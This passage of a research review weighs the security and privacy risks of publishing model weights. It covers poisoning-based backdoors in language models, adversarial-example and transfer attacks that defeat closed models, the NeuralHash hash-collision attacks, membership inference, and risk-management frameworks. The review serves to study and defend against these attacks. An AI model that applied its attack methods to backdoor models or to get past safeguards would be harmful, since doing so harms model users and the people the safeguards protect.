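These proofs concern attackers who control how the weights are produced. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who only plants poisoned data is more constrained. If the model learns which inputs count as triggers only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the attacker's training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore be too hard for the model as well. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found no exception.

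The defender's difficulty is getting the examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of inputs with and without the trigger, but having the weights does not provide one. Someone who has just downloaded a model and does not know whether it has a backdoor does not have such a sample.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A simple method changes every input value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

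x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y; θ))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how changing each input value affects the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, +1 or −1. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the corresponding term.

Tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results to get a score. A higher score makes "Merkel" more likely. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.001 to the score, but together they add 1.0. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, this can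 raise the probability of "Merkel" from 38% to 62%. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In the overview's illustration, adding noise multiplied by 0.007 to a photograph of Scholz makes the model label it "Merkel" with high confidence.

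Adversarial examples may work because deep networks, though nonlinear, can behave almost linearly for small changes to an input. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, credit this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and list several others, including the shape of the boundaries between classes. Hintersdorf and colleagues favour the view that models rely on patterns that help them classify images but mean nothing to people. Such weaknesses arise without an attacker, and the TrojAI researchers found that some work much like deliberate backdoors.

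An attacker without the weights needs about 1,001 queries to estimate the gradient by nudging each of the 1,000 inputs in turn, whereas an attacker with the weights needs one backward pass through the model. For a linear model, the attacker would only have to do this once, because the gradient is the same for every image. In a deep network the gradient depends on the input, and stronger attacks recalculate it after each small step. A ten-step attack would therefore take ten backward passes per image with the weights, or about 10,010 queries without them. The more efficient methods mentioned earlier need fewer queries, but a provider can still charge for them, limit them or notice the pattern.

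### Transfer to other models

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by crafting an adversarial example on a downloaded model and then using it against the target. If the target is an unmodified copy of the downloaded model, the example will work just as it did in testing. Success against a different model is called transfer. When this happens, publishing one model's weights also puts users of other models at risk.

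Ho and colleagues' work on face reconstruction, described in the previous section, gives mixed evidence on whether images that fool one model also fool another. Images that did not show the target often fooled a second classifier trained on the same private photographs, but Gemini, which Google had trained separately, accepted far fewer of the reconstructions. However, the two models were doing different tasks, and the images were reconstructions rather than slightly altered photographs.

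In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used open image encoders to alter pictures slightly so that closed commercial models would describe something other than what the pictures showed. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but much less often against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping weights private therefore does not reliably protect a model from attacks developed on open ones. Attackers can also use open language models to search for text that defeats the safeguards of other models.

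### NeuralHash

Some models run on users' devices even though their weights have not been openly published. In August 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. Its NeuralHash model would turn each photo into a 96-bit code on the user's device, and the system would compare that code with those of known images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the code was supposed to stay the same when someone resized or compressed the photo. Apple did not publish the weights, but within weeks outsiders had extracted a version of the model from Apple's operating systems. Apple said this was not the final version.

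Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues studied the extracted model in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). They used gradients to alter pictures slightly so that their codes changed, which would let illegal images escape detection. They also altered harmless pictures to match chosen codes, which could cast suspicion on an innocent person. Simple edits such as rotation could also change a code, so evading detection did not always require the weights. A model on a customer's phone gives an attacker much the same access as an open-weight model, even if its developer never meant to release it.

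Apple had planned a second check against false matches, using a different image-matching model that would stay on its servers. An altered picture would have had to fool this model too, and the attacker could neither inspect it nor query it freely. The second check would not have helped against evasion, because pictures that escaped the first match would never have reached it. Apple abandoned the system in December 2022.

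## Whether the benefits of openness outweigh the risks

Hintersdorf and colleagues survey attacks and then list four drawbacks and five benefits of publishing models. The table summarises these and adds a column for what each mainly concerns.

| | Item | Reasoning | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawback | Data privacy | Models can memorise personal data, which attackers may extract | Privacy |
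| Drawback | Exposure of vulnerabilities | Attackers can study a model closely and design stronger attacks | Security |
| Drawback | Regulation and licences | Users may struggle to meet industry rules, have to share their modifications, or infringe copyright | Law |
| Drawback | "Zero-day" vulnerabilities | A backdoor from poisoned data can stay hidden until someone triggers it | Security |
| Benefit | Transparency and auditing | Outsiders can examine a model and look for flaws | Security |
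| Benefit | Community and research collaboration | People can fix flaws together and test attacks and defences on new models | Security and privacy |
| Benefit | Customisation | Users can adapt a model to their own requirements with less data | Innovation and privacy |
| Benefit | Quality and peer review | Independent groups can catch major flaws in popular models | Security and privacy |
| Benefit | Faster development | Developers can build on existing models | Innovation |

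Hintersdorf and colleagues do not rank these items, and some overlap. Auditing, collaboration and peer review improve security only if outsiders find flaws and someone then fixes them, so a weakness in that process would reduce all three benefits. Faster development does not help a patient whose records leak from a model, so deciding whether it outweighs such a leak requires judging how much each matters.

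The privacy argument for customisation is incomplete. Adapting an existing model takes less data than training a new one, so fewer people's records are at risk. But membership inference works better on models fine-tuned on small datasets, so each of those people may face a greater risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own devices don't have to send sensitive data to another company. The overview does not mention this more direct privacy benefit.

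### Can outsiders find the flaws?

The case for letting outsiders inspect a system comes from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a design can make attacks harder, but consider it risky to rely on secrecy. Keeping a design secret doesn't remove its flaws, and if nobody discusses them, other designers may repeat them. Hall and colleagues also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

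Even for ordinary software, the evidence is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They also note that some flaws in open code have gone unnoticed for years.

Language models are harder to inspect than software. Programmers usually write source code for other people to read, and a reviewer can connect a line of code to what the program does. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights in this way, and the training data is too large to search in depth. Inspectors therefore need a separate detector for each kind of flaw, and the backdoor detectors in the previous section are seriously limited. Zingg and colleagues add that this opacity may also hinder attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what their poisoned data will do.

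Nobody can verify a model by repeating its training, so the published data and code that an auditor examines may not be what the developer used. Zingg and colleagues doubt that publication does much to deter dishonest developers if they are unlikely to get caught. The argument from open source software works better for the ordinary code that comes with a model. For example, researchers have found malicious loading scripts on Hugging Face, and reviewers can spot the malicious code in these as they would in any other program.

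Publishing weights has helped researchers find flaws. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses by studying open-weight models, then applied it to closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones.

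Someone who runs a model locally also knows that earlier test results still apply to it, because nobody can swap the model without their noticing. The provider of a closed model could do well on a benchmark with one model and serve customers a cheaper one, or change the model later. Users still can't tell from a local copy what happened during training.

Outsiders can find some flaws in a model without its weights. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, external evaluators found from its answers alone that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Published weights would have let them study the cause inside the model.

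### Can anyone fix them?

OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o problem by going back to an earlier version. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies people already had.

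Correcting a flaw is also difficult. A software patch usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through app stores or automatic updates. For language models, Zingg and colleagues describe the cheap methods, such as further fine-tuning or "unlearning" (training a model to lose particular knowledge), as unreliable. These methods sometimes only hide the problem. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but too expensive to repeat for every flaw. No established channel delivers patches to downloaded models, and an update may not work on a copy the user has modified.

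Developers of closed models have no better way to remove a flaw from the weights than developers of open models do, but they can filter the outputs, block an account or withdraw the model while they work on a solution.

Zingg and colleagues also point out that the person running a flawed model may not be the one it harms. A company with a security hole in its software has good reason to install a patch, and each company that does leaves attackers with one fewer target. Someone who uses a language model to harm others has no reason to install a safer version, and updates by honest users do not stop the misuse.

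The overview's claim that a community can fix problems promptly is more plausible for security attacks than for privacy attacks. A backdoor or an adversarial example usually harms the people who rely on the model, such as the owner of a door controlled by a face classifier, who will install a better classifier if one exists. Leaked training data harms the people in the data, and a corrected model does little for them because the attacker keeps the old copy. Someone could still extract a patient's records from the original, for example.

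### Privacy attacks as evidence

Hintersdorf and colleagues see one advantage in privacy attacks because people could use them to prove that a developer trained a model on their data without permission. Their example is *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), Getty sued in early 2023, alleging that Stability AI had scraped millions of works from Getty's database to train the model.

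The English High Court ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI in November 2025, but it did not decide whether training Stable Diffusion was lawful. Getty had dropped that claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such a copy, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The court held that they were not, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gave November 2026 as the date of the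 Court of Appeal hearing.

Membership inference can suggest that a photograph was in the training data, but it would not have filled either gap in Getty's case. It does not show which country the training computers were in. It also does not show that the weights contain a copy, because a photograph can influence training without leaving anything recoverable. Extracting a nearly identical picture from the model would be more relevant evidence of a copy.

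Even when the only dispute is whether a developer used certain data, evidence about a single item may be weak. Suppose a test flags 2% of the photographs used in training and 1% of those that were not. A flag then only doubles the odds that the developer used a particular photograph. A company with a large catalogue could combine many results for stronger evidence. Out of 100,000 photographs, the test should flag about 1,000 if none were used in training and about 2,000 if all were. If the results are largely independent, chance would usually shift these counts by only a few dozen, far too little to explain the difference.

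The company would still need to know that the false-alarm rate for its own pictures was 1%. To measure that rate, it would need similar pictures that it knew the developer had not used. If the comparison pictures were newer or in a different style, the test might flag them less often for that reason alone. An individual with only one photograph or medical record cannot combine results.

Published weights let claimants run such tests without the developer's cooperation. Published training data would be more useful because claimants could search it directly, but this also gives developers a reason not to disclose it. Zingg and colleagues report that fear of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less training data.

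The overview suggests that after a successful test, people could have the developer delete their data from the model. For an open-weight model, the deletion would change only the developer's copy and future downloads.

### What developers cannot undo

Developers who withhold a model's weights can still release them later, but they cannot undo a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

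The developer also cannot enforce rate limits, output filters or monitoring on downloaded copies. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patient letters, and a patient asks the hospital to remove their details. The hospital can block answers that contain the patient's name if the model is available only through its website, but if it has published the weights, people with a copy can ignore any filter it provides. Zingg and colleagues consider this a greater problem for models fine-tuned on confidential information than for general models, whose training data comes mostly from the public web.

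The overview leaves out another risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people can remove safeguards against misuse more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one.

### Proposals for managing the risks

Since developers have little control after release, most proposals concern what they should do beforehand. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas:

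- *Filtering training data.* A model that never learned something is hard to make reveal it. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole technical subjects than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it later.
- *Tamper-resistant training.* Developers try to build safeguards that survive further training. Independent testers have repeatedly broken such safeguards with much less effort than their inventors reported.
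- *Testing altered versions.* Evaluators modify a model as an attacker might and then measure what it can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release.
- *Staged release.* The developer gives access to a small group first and watches for problems before publishing the weights.
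- *Tracing models.* Watermarks in the weights and statistical comparisons can help establish which model someone is using and where it came from.

Many of these proposals respond to misuse, but some would also help against the attacks in the overview. Developers can filter out personal data, and tracing can reveal that a supposedly new model is an altered copy of an old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tracing as a priority on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

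Staged release addresses irreversibility most directly, because it gives testers time to find leaks and backdoors while the developer can still keep the weights private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend it for models of intermediate risk. Their framework, written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers publish the weights of green-zone models, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

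Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access, including through an interface. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The boundaries between the zones depend on judgement. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will use a model, who might attack it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope with the harm. They give no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model and reach different decisions.

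### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes testing arguments about open models by marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as web search. If an attacker could do the same harm as easily without the new model, that harm does not count against publishing the weights.

The privacy risks of releasing a model's weights should be compared with those of offering the same model only through an interface, because other models may never have been trained on the private records in question. The evidence in the earlier sections does not support a single conclusion for all the attacks in the overview. Some attacks recovered faces or books without the weights, while published weights made it much easier to compute gradients and measure memorisation. For misuse, the capabilities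 of other available models also matter, since someone whose request is refused by one model can use another.

Marginal risk is difficult to measure. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, each increase may look acceptable, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Comparing each release only with the models already available would miss this cumulative increase, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

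The case for publishing a model's weights is stronger when it rests on benefits that supervised access cannot provide. Running a model privately on one's own hardware, or continuing to use it after the developer withdraws it, requires a copy of the weights. An audit is not a benefit of publication if the auditor could examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Zingg and colleagues note that developers can give regulators such access, although fewer people would then scrutinise the model.

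### Two verdicts

Hintersdorf and colleagues encourage developers to keep publishing models. Zingg and colleagues, however, do not recommend a single level of openness. They suggest that open weights with closed data and a closed pipeline may be best for people who want to host and customise a model, and that a closed model may be better for people with little technical knowledge, who would gain little from having the weights. A government that has to approve models before release could inspect everything without requiring the developer to publish it.

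Hintersdorf et al. and Zingg et al. agree that published weights help both attackers and researchers, but they disagree about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Hintersdorf et al. expect the community to identify and fix problems promptly, so they think more inspection leads to safer models. Zingg et al. argue that attackers currently gain more from inspection, because developers cannot reliably repair a language model or stop people from using the old version. They also doubt that users can learn enough from published materials to avoid having to trust the developer.

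The reasons for doubt are strongest for large models, the ones Hintersdorf and colleagues are most confident about. The owner of a small face classifier could look through the training photographs, remove the suspicious ones and retrain the classifier. With a large language model, there is too much data to check thoroughly, and retraining costs too much to do often. But few organisations can afford to train such a model, so publishing one gives other people more than publishing a small classifier would. Zingg and colleagues call for research to measure how much open weights, data and pipelines each add to the security risk.
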